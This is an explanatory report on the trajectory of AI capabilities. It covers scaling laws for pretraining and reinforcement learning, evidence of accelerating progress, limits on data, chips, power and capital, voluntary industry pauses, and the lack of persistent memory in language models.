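Developers can predict a model's loss, its average error in guessing the next piece of text, from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

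The table uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022): E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Each row has ten times the parameters and ten times the text of the row above it, so it takes about a hundred times the computing power.

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Computing power | Loss | Computing power needed to cut the loss by another 0.1 |
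|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 2.2 times as much |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 5.5 times as much |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 55 times as much |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 5 million times as much |

Every hundredfold increase in computing power halves the part of the loss above its floor, E, but repeated cuts of the same size soon become unaffordable. The first cut of 0.1 requires slightly more than doubling the computing power, and the last is far beyond any developer's budget.

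A loss close to E doesn't mean ability is close to a ceiling. Most words in a text are easy to predict, so the last few hundredths of the loss could come from many of the errors that matter in difficult reasoning.

### Several models from one base

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, offers more direct evidence for a second curve. The firm reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models came from what the company did after pretraining.

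That improvement was large. In the scores behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. o1 followed a month later with 142.3, o3 reached 146.8 in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining but no comparable training in reasoning, scored 137.2.

GPT-4.5 therefore scored about 7 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored more than 12 points higher. The scores are uncertain by several points, and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in more than size. But they suggest that additional pretraining still helped and that reasoning helped more. SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, which suggests that at least part of the slowdown came from one company's engineering troubles.

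### A separate ceiling for each training recipe

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured them in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is one hour on one AI chip. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems that they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve to the share of attempts that succeeded:

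R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the starting success rate and C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, M is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the pretraining formula.) The formula gives exactly a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of C. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so the log-linear gains that Amodei describes are compatible with a ceiling further on.

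In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run correctly predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 0.645. According to that curve, the model made 93% of its possible gain in the first 50,000 GPU-hours and only about 5% in the next 50,000.

This forecast worked, unlike forecasts from METR's data, because the run had already passed its midpoint, at about 11,000 GPU-hours, and the data included the bend. The choice of curve also mattered. A power law fitted to the same part of the run put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score, but that estimate fell to 0.74 when Khatri and colleagues left out more of the early data.

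The ceiling moved when they changed the recipe:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches of attempts (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| A larger base model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The fitted ceilings vary by about 0.02 between identical runs, so these differences are probably real, but they don't simply add up. In the final recipe, which combined the best choices, removing the precise arithmetic hardly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. Many other well-known tricks changed how fast a model approached its ceiling but barely changed the ceiling itself. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings and ended up worse.

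The larger base model raised the ceiling most, and it overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning. How far reasoning can improve therefore depends partly on the pretrained model, so reasoning is not a separate curve that has replaced pretraining. Better pretraining could improve both the base model and the reasoning built on it.

Khatri and colleagues used a fixed set of about 53,000 problems, so using more computing power meant going through the same problems again. A company that keeps adding new problems may not reach the same ceiling. The success rate in the study can't exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable, but that doesn't explain ceilings as low as 61%.

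*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers these experiments, adopts the same formula and ranks model size as the most influential of the things developers can scale. The survey endorses the formula but does not repeat the experiment. Khatri and colleagues left it to others to work out how the ceiling depends on pretraining, model size and the supply of problems together. Without knowing that relationship, we can't use their result to determine where reinforcement learning as a whole levels off.

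### What more reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows scores on a mathematics contest rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the length of the model's reasoning. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep. Giving the model 100 times as much computing power for reasoning raised its score from about 20% to 80%, but the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

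One possible explanation is that a model's attempts get longer as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing power grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the computing power then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart.

Ord then estimates how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to match a jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to need about 100 times the pretraining. Earlier research suggests that that much pretraining is worth about 1,000 times the computing power at the time of use. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, or 1,000,000 times the computing power. This last step is very sensitive, since the answer would be about 30,000 if reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as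 many.

The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra computing power because developers started from almost nothing. When reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computing power as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total used for training by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%, raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 3.75% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. Ord thinks that xAI's Grok 4 had reached about 100% by July 2025.

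Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Running them would take five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5. Developers would then have to rely mainly on using more computation for each answer, which makes every answer more expensive, whereas training is a one-off cost.

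Ord's line is much shallower than the curves that Khatri and colleagues found. With their standard recipe, a model needs only about four times the computing power to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain, and then it levels off. Both findings could be right if a company climbs a long, shallow line by moving through many short, steep curves as it adds new problems, better recipes and larger models. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing-power axes of its charts, so outsiders can't check how much it relied on each of these. If this reading is right, Ord's line measures how much computing power recent progress has taken, including the search for better recipes, and one good idea could change its slope.

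### The faster pace since 2024

If reasoning started a new curve, scores on broad measures of ability should have started rising faster at about the same time. Epoch AI looked for such a change in its index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines to their scores, requiring the lines to meet. It tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and chose the one that gave the smallest errors.

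The best date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. When it resampled the models, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of the estimates. Two lines also predicted the data better than one after a penalty for the added complexity, though Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve.

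The join comes five months before the release of o1-preview, and its entire 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, falls before that release. Reasoning could still be the cause, because the method fits two lines that have to meet, which doesn't allow a sudden jump. Suppose the index rose at 8.3 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points, and then rose at 15.5 points a year. The steeper line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one in April 2024, so the method could put the join months too early.

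Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it compared eight curves on four measures of ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted results up to six months ahead. On the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

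Other causes may have contributed. The best model of early April 2024 scored only 1.5 points above GPT-4, which was 13 months older, so part of the later growth may have been a recovery from a slow year. In late May, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 without o1's kind of reasoning, 4 points above the previous best model, though its score is uncertain by several points. Developers were also changing several things at once, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each answer, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Ho and colleagues, who developed the index's method, caution that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

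The choice of tests could also have exaggerated the change. Lewis points out in *General capability* that benchmarks depend partly on the models they are meant to measure, and gives the 2024 acceleration as an example. If designers write more mathematics and coding tests because models are getting good at those subjects, an index built from those tests will give more weight to the skills improving fastest.

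The speed-up was strongest in these subjects, where programs can check answers. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of earlier results, too few to rule out an acceleration. The new curve may therefore be much steeper for some skills than for others.

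The faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI found a rate of 15.5 points a year for the period after the break, and later estimates are close to that, at 14 since late 2024 and 16.4 since August 2025 in OpenAI's own version of the index. Ord expected cheap reinforcement learning to end, but no slowdown is visible. Companies may have paid more for it, found better training methods or returned to pretraining, and the index doesn't show which.

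METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled, which could be the start of another curve. But the estimate covers only one company, and according to the website Globaia, it is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### A few large inventions or many small improvements

Whether AI progresses through a series of curves also depends on how much past progress came from rare inventions. Researchers often measure an invention by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computing power needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling every eight months. This trend seems to reflect a steady supply of new ideas.

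In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the ideas behind algorithmic progress by training small transformers, removing one improvement at a time, and measuring how much more computing power a model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made training small models 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the gains overlapped.

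They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. To reach one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the amount of computing power a developer has.

Extending these trends to a typical 2023 budget for a notable model gives the following breakdown. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total.

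| Source of the gain | Times more efficient at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The second row refers to work by Hoffmann and colleagues, who showed that earlier developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The mistake mattered little in small models and more in large ones. By this account, two changes produced 88% of the gain, and much of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas came from growing computing budgets, which made the same two changes more valuable every year.

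The experiments are small for such a broad conclusion. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 comes from extending the fitted lines to far larger amounts of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two lines' slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, and better settings might narrow the gap.

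Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the architecture used for comparison. The efficiency advantage of the newest transformers modelled over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as budgets increase, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extends the first trend could predict rapid progress that nobody using transformers would notice.

Other researchers give more credit to small improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Over several decades, better methods in these fields brought roughly 50% to 100% as much improvement as better hardware did, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace thought her sample was optimistic, since people tend to measure fields that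 are doing well.

For language models, many of the small steps may have been in the data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compare improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in training text. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public collections covered far more of the internet, and their makers trained programs to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han write that a naive reading of their result is that better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes a similar argument about progress within a paradigm.

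These findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts there leaves out the biggest change in the table. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, and better data could explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between their 3,360 and the earlier 22,000. Even if small improvements explained the whole gap, the two large changes would still account for 72% of the gain since 2012. Large inventions could therefore start new curves, while small improvements drive progress along each one.

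Estimates of total software progress are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change them by almost a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that seem to agree that costs halve every six to eight months. Two are about training and the third is about running a finished model, so they don't confirm one another.

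On training efficiency alone, reasoning was a smaller step than the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that it was worth about ten times as much pretraining, though at a much higher cost per answer. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth. The transformer's advantage was also modest on small models, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even do worse than its rivals on small models but better on large ones. A laboratory that tests new ideas only on small models might therefore discard an advance as important as the transformer.

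The same dependence on scale would make progress more fragile. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. Even AI systems that could invent new methods very quickly would then have to wait for more chips before those methods helped.

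## How long data, computing power and money can keep growing

A capability curve can flatten because the method has little room left to improve, or because developers can't get more text, chips, electricity or money. If the best methods need large training runs to show their advantage, such a shortage could slow progress even while researchers keep finding new ideas. Developers are much closer to the limits on some of these inputs than on others.

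### Text and other training data

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated in a later revision that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. By its estimate, only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough for training, but developers can train on the same text several times, which has much the same effect as having three to five times as much. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

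The largest training sets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a fortyfold increase takes 4.2 years, so the median estimate is that models will use the whole stock by 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032. Errors in the estimated size of the stock change the date little, because a stock twice as large would last only about nine and a half months longer.

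An estimate based on computing power gives a similar date. A training run that used all this text efficiently would need about 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about a hundredth of that. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size 2.9 years later, around the middle of 2028. The date would be a few months later still if about half of Grok 4's computing power was used for reinforcement learning, as Ord thinks, because that half needed little new text.

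Synthetic text can reduce the computing power needed for training, but it does not make up for a shortage of real text. Stanford HAI cites research in which mixing the two made pretraining five to ten times faster, but the final model was no better than one trained on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. New web pages are also becoming a poorer source of human writing, since AI has generated about half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to one analysis in the Stanford HAI report. Some companies now pay for text, as Amazon did in May 2025 when it licensed content from the New York Times.

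Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage of text more, because it needs problems with checkable answers rather than trillions of words of human prose. Stanford HAI finds good evidence that synthetic data helps at this stage. Staff and models can keep writing new problems, so nobody can count the supply as Villalobos and colleagues counted web pages. Reinforcement learning mainly helps in subjects like mathematics and code, so running out of text would probably slow progress in other skills first.

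### Chips and the size of training runs

Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. The rates in the table come from the 5 November version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except the figure for the largest data centre, which comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train frontier language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
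| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | Since 2023 |

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. Supply also depends on a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all the leading chips.

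Training runs have used more computing power partly because they last longer. Epoch AI found that their length has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in computing power would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

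Developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world total roughly tripled. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world total kept tripling, a combined share of 20% would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their computing power could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

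The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 6 million by then, so another company would have to build a site larger than Hyperion for the trend to continue.

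### Electricity and the grid

AI data centres had about 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 13.5 a year earlier and close to New York state's peak demand. At that growth rate, capacity would pass 300 gigawatts by the end of 2028, roughly two-thirds of average US electricity use. More efficient chips help only a little, because the computation per watt of the best ones has improved by roughly 26% a year, or about tenfold over the past decade.

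Getting power to the right place is a more immediate problem than the world's total energy supply. A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but a new American power plant typically waits several years for a grid connection, and a long transmission line can take a decade. Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site with gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, but turbine makers also have long order backlogs.

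These limits were already delaying projects in late 2026. *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, mentions continuing shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres. Microsoft had the money to spend but cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

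### Money and the revenue to support it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Google, Meta and Amazon together no longer bring in enough cash to cover their running costs and investment. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after both, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting these results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that AI investors were comparing returns with the cost of capital for the first time since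 ChatGPT's launch.

Spending may still rise quickly in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, about 1.6 times the 2026 figure. If chips improved at their recent rate, that money would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026, close to the current growth rate. But Bank of America expects the companies to be about $163 billion short, so the forecast depends on lenders and shareholders providing the rest.

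Demand from paying customers is the strongest reason for investment in AI to keep growing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Its spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 55% of its revenue, down from 201%.

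Anthropic has commitments worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional, according to a New York Times count cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $81 billion a year. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $147 billion a year, roughly three times its rate in the second quarter. Revenue would reach that level in less than a year at the pace of early 2026, but growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He thinks it has probably picked up since.

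Growth in computing power becomes harder to sustain once the leading developers already use most of the world's chips. To keep quadrupling their computing power each year, their spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, with better chips supplying the rest. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers possible for all AI investment in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output, the 2030 figure would be well over a tenth of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically. Even without that acceleration, it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because flat spending still adds chips every year, and newer chips do more for the same price.

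### What slower growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put numbers on the delay. They started from two equations:

h = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here h is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. The function F converts C and A into h. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is the computing power spent on experiments, λ sets how much those experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better.

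If E grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the model only if F is a power law. The growth rate of horizons is then proportional to that of computing power. If computing power goes from quadrupling each year to doubling, its exponential growth rate halves, and so does that of the horizon.

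Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. Horizons rose with computing power at similar rates in both families, though the gains slowed slightly in the largest models. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

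One forecast estimates future computing power from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, models reach a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach an 80% chance seven years later than they otherwise would. If the gains tail off as they did in the largest test models, the delay in reaching a 50% chance on week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

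A simpler case shows why distant milestones are delayed most. Suppose the best horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every seven months, and the growth rate of computing power halves in January 2028. Each later doubling then takes 14 months, which adds another seven months to the delay.

| Length of task | Date with no slowdown | Date with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | April 2028 | August 2028 | 4 months |
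| One year of work (2,000 hours) | May 2030 | October 2032 | 2.4 years |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | May 2032 | September 2036 | 4.3 years |

The slowdown doubles whatever waiting time is left when it begins, so it has little effect on forecasts for month-long tasks. For ten-year tasks, it matters more than most disagreements about the current trend.

The dates are already doubtful, because horizons have doubled in less than seven months since 2024. The model also leaves out researchers' labour. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving the growth of computing power would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change it much more, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if software alone began to drive rapid progress.

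### How far better methods can compensate

Estimates of efficiency gains vary because researchers measure different things. The table converts four of them to yearly rates.

| Source | Gain per year | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 times | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, from a list of known changes |
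| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (95% interval 2 to 37) | All training, judged by time horizons |
| Epoch AI | 1.8 times | Agent work done per unit of computing power, 2025 to 2026 |

The estimate from time horizons is the broadest because Whitfill and colleagues credit algorithms with all the growth that computing power can't explain, including the benefits of reinforcement learning and anything else that lengthens horizons. The estimate depends on how strongly horizons respond to computing power in just two families of models, which helps explain its very wide interval. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is the lowest of the three for training because it covers only changes they could identify. Epoch AI's figure, from its data insight of 18 November, is for gains in running finished models, which make AI cheaper to use without necessarily making the next model better.

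Even by a middling estimate, improvements in methods would considerably soften a shortage of computing power. With computing power growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective computing power grows 15-fold. If growth in computing power slowed to 2.5-fold a year and methods kept improving as before, effective computing power would grow 7.5-fold, about 74% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If methods slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the pace would drop to 57%.

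Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress in methods need not slow so much. METR's study of Anthropic's progress found that the pace roughly doubled, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Globaia, METR guesses that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. The model leaves out this kind of labour, which could offset a chip shortage for a while, although researchers would still need computing power to test the AI's ideas.

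### Slowdowns that companies choose

AI companies also held back their own training in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Schulman and Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. OpenAI said in August that it had ["temporarily slowed the pace of scaling"], and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy.

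Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development on the same day in September. Later that month, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

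Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a longer but only partial pause. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, smaller research projects were continuing, and Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

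Pauses of this length would hardly show on a chart. If horizons double every four months, an 11-day delay lowers the horizon on a given date by about 6%, and a six-week delay by about 21%. Both differences are well within METR's error bars.

A standing rule would have a larger effect. If companies had to stop for three months of safety work after every six months of development, the average doubling time would rise from four months to six. If the required pauses grew longer as models became more capable, growth would slow gradually, and the chart would bend like an S-curve even though the training methods still worked. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, a policy that would put a ceiling on the curve.

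For now, competition makes a long voluntary slowdown unlikely. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Amodei wants Congress to make his proposals law, and Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents them as a minimum.

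Other evidence could help show whether progress slowed because companies chose to hold back, because chips were scarce, or because the method was nearing its limit. If several companies held back, their competitors' models should keep improving, and their own should improve quickly once they resumed. A chip shortage should raise the price of renting chips, as it did by about 30% in early 2026. If the method were near its limit, companies that kept scaling would gain little from the extra computing power, and demand for chips to train larger models should weaken. Outsiders might see these signs late, because companies can keep their best models private for months.

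## Whether persistent memory needs a new architecture

A language model does not get better at a job by doing it, a weakness that Sutton and Patel both stress and that more text and chips would not by themselves fix. Suppose a company's AI assistant writes a sales report every Monday. The manager wants refunded orders left out of revenue, but the assistant includes them. The manager points this out and the assistant corrects the report, but it makes the same mistake the next week, and the manager is still correcting it six months later.

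A new employee would have needed to be told the refund rule once or twice. The employee would also have picked up things the manager never put into words, such as which customers deserve a comment and when a bad week is only noise. The refund rule fits in one sentence, so a saved note could hold it. It is much less clear whether any note could hold the employee's judgement, and most of the disagreement about persistent memory concerns such abilities.

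### Why a language model forgets

A language model can hold information in its weights or in its context window, the limited text it can consider at once. Developers freeze the weights before release. If a manager corrects the assistant, the correction enters the context window and the assistant follows it for the rest of the session, but nothing carries it over to the next one.

A model can learn quite a lot within a session. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described writing a piece with a model passage by passage. Its first few suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote some paragraphs himself, it began to make good ones. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his style.

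Developers can lengthen the window, but every extra token takes up memory. In each layer, a transformer stores a key and a value for every token. Later tokens use the key to find that token, and the value holds its content. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) explains that this store grows in proportion to the text and soon needs more memory than the model's weights. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If the sales assistant handled 200,000 tokens of emails, orders and drafts each working day, it would fill that window in ten days. Six months of work would come to about 26 million tokens.

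When the context window is full, the harness usually replaces older text with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would then often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Developers also have reasons to keep the weights frozen. If a public model updated itself after every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Customers also follow different rules. If one company leaves refunds out of revenue and another reports them separately, a model that serves both should not learn either rule as generally true.

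### The case that the limit is deep

Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, nobody learns to play by reading them. Patel thinks much office work is like this, and that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

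Dwarkesh Patel had spent over 100 hours building AI tools to tidy his transcripts and choose clips, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. He still hired people for this work because they improved over time. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his channel as well as a person would. After another year of AI progress, he made the same argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026.

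Patel expects the value of AI to rise sharply if someone solves the problem, because copies of a model could work in many jobs and pool what they learn. That would look like the start of a new curve. But he expects companies to release a poor early version first, which would make the start less abrupt. In a later essay, which a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand would learn less, so this curve would flatten too.

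Some researchers share part of his concern. Millidge described to Patel a scenario in which AI generalises poorly and continual learning remains unsolved.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this weakness. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, up from 27 for GPT-4. GPT-5's only zero was in long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 had also scored zero. This ability includes applying a user's rules, preferences and corrections consistently and without a reminder, which the sales assistant fails to do.

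By that wording, an assistant that reliably looked up a saved note would seem to pass. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a memory that changes with experience. The zero may partly reflect this view of what should count as memory.

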